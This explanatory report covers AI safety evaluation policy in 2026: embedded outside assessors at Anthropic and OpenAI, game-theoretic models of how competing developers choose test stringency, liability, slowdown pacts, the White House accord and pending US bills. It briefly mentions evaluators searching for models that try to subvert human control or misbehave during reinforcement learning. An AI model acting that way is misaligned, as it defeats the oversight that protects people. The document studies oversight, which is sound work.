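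For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal training metrics and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers, from 12 August to 29 October. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was able to reveal that the redactions mattered, and told readers that they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

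An earlier review had a more open result, even though its terms were formally weaker. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact anything, but Anthropic redacted nothing. They had seen only an internal report, whereas the later team had seen commercial secrets. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence but also more information that they can't publish, and competition between developers increases the amount they have to withhold.

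OpenAI announced its programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks and terms differ considerably.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to look for attempts by models to subvert human control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. The team can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the team can report the refusal.

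METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this sounds a lot like contract work.

Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has published its conditions in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. They take no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve each person, decides on requests for further access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to the safety committee of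 the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce writes that the arrangement isn't comparable to employee-like access.

Critics also compared the programme with the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

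These arrangements change incentives less than the Gujarat reforms did. The developer still picks its assessors and decides how much they see, and no one repeats a random sample of their work. The arrangements do reduce one kind of secrecy, because Transluce plans to publish which requests OpenAI approved and declined. Readers will then know something about how thoroughly the assessors were able to investigate. The bank lacked similar information when it could see only passes and fails.

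### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that competition can also push safety standards up, which he calls a "race to the top." In his account, a company that does visible safety work wins admirers and attracts talented staff. Its rivals then copy the work to avoid looking worse, so the first company loses its advantage but the whole industry ends up safer.

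The argument resembles the contest with visible thresholds, where the bank could see both tests, so A gained by choosing one slightly harder than B's. If developers compete this way, we should expect them to match each other on whatever outsiders can easily observe and do less about the rest.

The spread of safety frameworks is consistent with developers responding to their rivals. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with frameworks. But governments also applied pressure. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks, and some laws now require them. Developers that published after the summit may have been responding to governments rather than to Anthropic.

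The assessor programmes are a clearer example of one developer responding to another, because Altman made OpenAI's pledge in response to Anthropic's. OpenAI matched the announcement within the season but offered narrower access, which is roughly what the visible-threshold model predicts. The narrower access may also just be temporary, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

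The race-to-the-top argument is weakest for promises that could slow a company down. A public commitment to pause was the most demanding part of Anthropic's original policy. If the race to the top were strong, rivals would have matched that commitment firmly enough for Anthropic to keep it. Instead, Anthropic dropped the unconditional version because it expected rivals to continue development. It still lists setting an example among its ways of promoting the industry recommendations, but its account now implies that this works reliably only for measures rivals can adopt without falling behind.

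By setting an example, developers' voluntary safety frameworks may have influenced lawmakers more than they influenced other developers. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. For measures too burdensome to spread by example, Anthropic's current policy proposes that outside bodies decide whether each developer's safety argument is good enough.

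## Rules that limit which tests developers may choose

An outside body can set a floor (the easiest test it allows), a cap (the hardest), or both, and let developers choose any test within those limits. Banerjee and colleagues analyze the effect of these limits when A and B compete for one contract and the bank sees both thresholds. Without limits, the developers spread their choices over the whole range from 0 to 1, and the bank's selection error is 0.23056.

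### Floors and caps when the judge sees the difficulty

Let a be the floor and b the cap. Suppose B uses the hardest allowed test, b. If A does the same, it wins half the time. If A uses an easier test, it has to pass while B fails, so its best option is the easiest allowed test, which wins with probability (1 − a)b. So A has no reason to move away from the cap if

(1 − a)b ≤ ½.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that when this condition holds, the only equilibrium is for both developers to use the hardest allowed test, b. When it fails, each developer chooses b some of the time and otherwise picks from a range that starts at a and stops short of b. Developers avoid tests just below b because they would fail them nearly as often as b, and would lose to a rival who chose b whenever both got the same result.

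The table applies their formulas to several rules.

| Allowed thresholds | What developers choose | Selection error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Anything in the range | 0.23056 |
| 0 to 0.79 | 0.79 about 31% of the time, otherwise 0 to 0.64 | 0.22975 |
| 0 to 0.5 | Always 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 about 80% of the time, otherwise 0.25 to 0.41 | 0.266 |
| 0.6 to 1 | Always 1 | 0.5 |

A cap at 0.79 is the best single range of allowed thresholds that Banerjee and colleagues found, and it prevents less than one mistake per 1,000 contests. Without the cap, developers choose thresholds above 0.79 about 15% of the time. With it, those choices move down to 0.79, and another 17% of choices move up to 0.79 because no rival can choose a higher threshold. As a result, both developers use the same test in about a tenth of contests, and the bank learns less when the tests are the same.

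A cap at 0.5 meets the condition exactly, so both developers take the median test and the bank makes 19 more mistakes per 1,000 than it would with no rule. Lower caps are worse, and at 0.2 the error is 34%.

With a floor of 0.5 or more and no cap, both developers choose a test that no system can pass, so the bank has to guess between them. The floor rules out the easier tests that would normally be a better choice. At 0.6, it leaves A at most a 40% chance of passing, which is worse than the 50% chance of winning the contract that A gets by matching B. This outcome depends on failure being free. With a floor of 0.6, it would not hold if failing cost a developer more than a quarter of the contract's value. It would also not hold if the bank could refuse both systems.

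If the bank chose the thresholds itself, it would draw them from the range 0.25 to 0.75, and the error would be 5/24, or about 0.208. Limiting developers to the same range gives an error of 0.266, because they choose thresholds clustered at the top of it. Such a rule controls which tests developers may use but not how often they use each one.

### A menu with only two tests

Banerjee and colleagues also consider a menu with two thresholds, a = 1 − √2/2 (about 0.293) and b = √2/2 (about 0.707). With these values, (1 − a)b is exactly ½, so if A takes the easy test and B the hard one, each wins half the time. The same is true if both take the same test. Neither developer can gain by switching, so every combination of choices is an equilibrium.

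If the developers choose different tests, the selection error is 0.172, close to the 0.167 that the bank could achieve by assigning 1/3 and 2/3, and the outcome is fair to both sides, which that assignment is not. If both choose the same test, the error is 0.293, and if each chooses by tossing a coin, it averages 0.232. The regulator could get them to choose different tests by suggesting who takes which, since neither developer would have a reason to object. But if failing a test harms a developer even slightly, the easy test is better for both, and the error returns to 0.293.

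The unequal equilibrium matters because, when both developers behave alike, no common menu does as well as the bank's independent draws. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the error in any symmetric equilibrium is at least 5/24 + 1/82,944. They first show that, for some threshold, the share of choices below it must differ by at least 1/24 from the share under the bank's best draws. They then show that a difference of ε adds at least ε³/6 to the error, which is 1/82,944 when ε is 1/24.

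That is about one extra mistake in 83,000 contests, so the proof rules out a perfect menu but gives little indication of how good a menu could be. Some menus of separate thresholds do better than the full range containing them, and the best common menu is still unknown. If the regulator can give each developer a different menu, it can offer 1/3 to one and 2/3 to the other.

### Where a floor makes tests stricter

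Floors do harm in this contest because developers already want to look strict. But when the bank sees only passes and fails, each developer wants the easiest test allowed, so both choose the regulator's floor. The table assumes the regulator can check thresholds that the bank can't see.

| Floor, with no cap | Error if the bank sees thresholds | Error if the bank sees only results |
|---|---|---|
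| None | 23% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 27% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 31% |

The same floor of 0.5 halves the error in one case and doubles it in the other. A regulator that doesn't know which case it faces could set both the floor and the cap at 0.5, which in effect requires every developer to use the same test and makes the error 25% in both cases. Free choice does better only if the regulator is more than about 93% sure that buyers can see how hard the tests are.

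A floor also works well when every developer can win, as with a licence. A regulator that needs an average quality of 0.7 would get a threshold of 0.4 from a developer left to choose. With a floor of 0.7, the developer has to use the test that the regulator would have written, and the pass rate falls from 60% to 30%. (A minimum standard had a similar benefit when sellers could conceal failed tests.)

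When testing causes delay and accidents hurt everyone, a minimum stringency can help the developers too. In the earlier illustration, each developer bore 12.5% of the harm and chose not to test, so an accident was certain and each expected a payoff of zero. If a rule requires a stringency of at least 0.5, both choose 0.5. The chance of an accident falls to 25%, and each developer's expected payoff rises to 0.375. Each would like to test thoroughly if its rival had to do the same, and the rule applies to both.

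In all these cases, the minimum standard has to cover the whole test. If it covers only the written trigger level, a developer can meet it and still put less effort into eliciting the model's capabilities.

### When stricter tests discourage safety work

The calculations so far hold the quality of the systems fixed. Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton let project designers decide how much to invest in quality. They find that designers prefer less rigorous evaluations than funders would want once the projects exist, which fits the results for a single developer. They also find that more informative evaluations and more available funding both tend to reduce investment in quality, so either can leave funders with fewer good projects.

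In a simple example, a regulator can see how much safety work a developer has done and approves any system it believes is at least 50% likely to be safe. Approval is worth 1 to the developer, and work that makes its system safe with probability p costs 2.5p². If the developer designs its own test, it can choose one that passes every safe system and an equal number of unsafe ones, so its chance of approval is 2p. With a perfect test, which passes only safe systems, that chance falls to p.

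| | Developer's own test | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of safety the developer pays for | 40% | 20% |
| Safe systems approved, per 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Unsafe systems approved, per 100 | 40 | 0 |

When the developer chooses its own test, each one-point increase in the chance that its system is safe raises the chance of approval by two points, so the developer does twice as much safety work as it would under a perfect test. Requiring the perfect test therefore halves the number of safe systems, but it also keeps out all the unsafe ones. A regulator that gives equal weight to approving a safe system and approving an unsafe one still prefers the perfect test, and a regulator worried about severe accidents would prefer it more strongly.

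The effect also depends on the regulator being able to see the safety work. If it can't, the developer does this work only to improve its chance of passing, and a test that passes many unsafe systems weakens that incentive. In the example, the developer would then do enough safety work for a 16% chance of a safe system under its own test, and still 20% under the perfect one. Regulators can probably see some safety work, such as staffing and published research, but much of it happens inside the company. The finding supports rewarding safety work directly more than it supports keeping tests easy.

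### Publishing, assigning and liability

Publishing how hard tests are gives developers a reason to choose strict ones. In the hidden-threshold contest, the bank's error fell from 50% to 27% when it had a 50% chance of learning the thresholds. A regulator could get much of this benefit by publishing trigger levels, token budgets and numbers of attempts, while keeping the questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models to answer them.

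The US government has so far kept its own standard private. An executive order in June 2026 encouraged developers to give the government 30 days of access before a release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The voluntary framework for reviewing those models was still unpublished on 9 September, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Customers also can't tell how much a favourable review is worth if the standard is secret.

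Assigning evaluators and paying them from a central fund would remove an evaluator's reason to please the developer it tests. The Gujarat trial supports combining this with repeat measurements. The remedy changes who runs the test, so it would do little about a lenient threshold set by the developer.

Liability changes how much of the harm a developer pays for. In the version of the race where only the developer that released the system pays for an accident, a developer that bears 12.5% of the damage chooses a stringency of 0.27, and the chance of an accident is 54%. If it bears all the damage, it chooses 0.88, and the chance falls to 1.4%. Penalties for failed tests pushed developers towards easier tests. Liability avoids this problem because the developer pays for the accident itself, which an easier test makes more likely.

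A developer can't pay more in damages than it has. If an accident does $400 billion of damage and the developer is worth $50 billion, it bears at most 12.5% of the damage, even if it is legally liable for all of it. Liability is therefore weakest for the worst accidents, unless developers must also carry insurance.

### Agreements to slow down

None of these measures removes the advantage of releasing first. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. If an agreement kept developers from falling behind when they tested for longer, the loss from delay in the earlier illustration would fall to zero and both developers would choose the strictest test.

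In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask whether profit-seeking companies could keep to such a pace without government help. In the equilibrium where they do, the developer that is behind races to catch up. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold, then pauses until either its rival or safety knowledge catches up. When the two developers are level, they advance together at the speed of safety research.

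What an agreement must do depends on the level of danger. When the danger is intermediate, the agreement may only need to convince each developer that the other will slow down. When the danger is low, the agreement needs enforcement, because each developer gains by racing. Faster safety research makes it easier for developers to keep AI progress in line with that research. But they may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can, because each may expect the other to speed up.

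Timing also matters, because developers that are level with each other but too far past the safety threshold race even in the equilibrium built around keeping pace. Existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, and the pause must last longer the further developers are past the threshold. Suppose safety knowledge advances at half the developers' top speed and the risk of disaster is a constant 10% a year. Developers that are half a year of full-speed progress past the threshold need a one-year pause, with about a 10% chance of disaster. Developers that are two years past it need a four-year pause, with about a 33% chance.

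Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary promises than Fudenberg and Koh. In Gan's model, each developer sets its speed only once, so it can break a pledge to follow a common pace without its rival responding, and the pledge would not hold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can watch each other and react. Which model is closer to reality depends mostly on how quickly companies would notice that a rival had secretly sped up.

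Even a moderate binding rule would lower the risk in Gan's scenario. The best common rule that delays AI by no more than 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. Gan also finds that developers would slow down voluntarily if they all published every advance in capabilities at once, since nobody could get ahead. This is a theoretical limit, because in practice developers publish late and leave out private research. Publishing would also help foreign rivals.

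Competition law is a further obstacle. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The criticism is reasonable, because a joint slowdown could also protect the leading companies from newcomers. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Agreeing on a common test is probably easier to defend than agreeing on when to release products.

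### The White House accord

The companies' main joint commitment so far deals with controls and audits. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, together with executives of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

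- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it says that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

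The accord sets no minimum stringency for any test, though its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so they may set one later. An outside auditor can tell a board whether the company's controls work, but Gan notes that the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results, so customers may learn nothing about how strict the tests were. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House's AI task force, SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A developer that hires its own auditor can still choose a lenient one.

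Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speed as before. In Gan's model, audits that made safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed. But developers would respond by raising the share of computing power they use for capabilities from 50% to 61%, which would undo part of the benefit and leave the chance at 66%. The model doesn't represent the audits themselves, so it can't show how well they would find problems.

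### Who would write the tests

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. Developers can sign a code of practice to show compliance, but each company still defines its own risk levels under the code and explains why it considers a risk acceptable. The code's expectations about testing time and independent evaluators serve as partial minimum standards. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate models itself, and its timetable gave the Commission enforcement powers from August 2026.

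In the United States, a coalition including ARI (2026) asked Senate leaders on 16 September to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. It also asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Three proposals in Congress would meet some of these demands. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

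| Rule | Who decides what a model must pass | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers set risk levels, and the Commission can check them | In force |
| White House accord | Each company | Signed, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | The regulator evaluates models, with no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator must approve an advanced model before release | Bill |
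| SAFE AI Act | The regulator, with government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July to set uniform national standards and avoid differing state rules, with duties that depended on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor, has since put forward the revised version. It has no binding standards, so it leaves developers more freedom over thresholds than the other two proposals do, although the power to block a model could still make them cautious.

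Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licence that every developer could obtain. Its effect on stringency would depend on who designs the evaluations used in each application. If the regulator only judges evidence that developers supply, developers have reason to choose the easiest test that will persuade the regulator. If the regulator also designs the evaluations, it can set the minimum stringency at the level it wants.

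Of the three proposals before Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would change the most incentives. Under it, evaluators inside the companies could see how thoroughly developers run their tests. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Congress had passed none of the three proposals by 4 December, and any not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.
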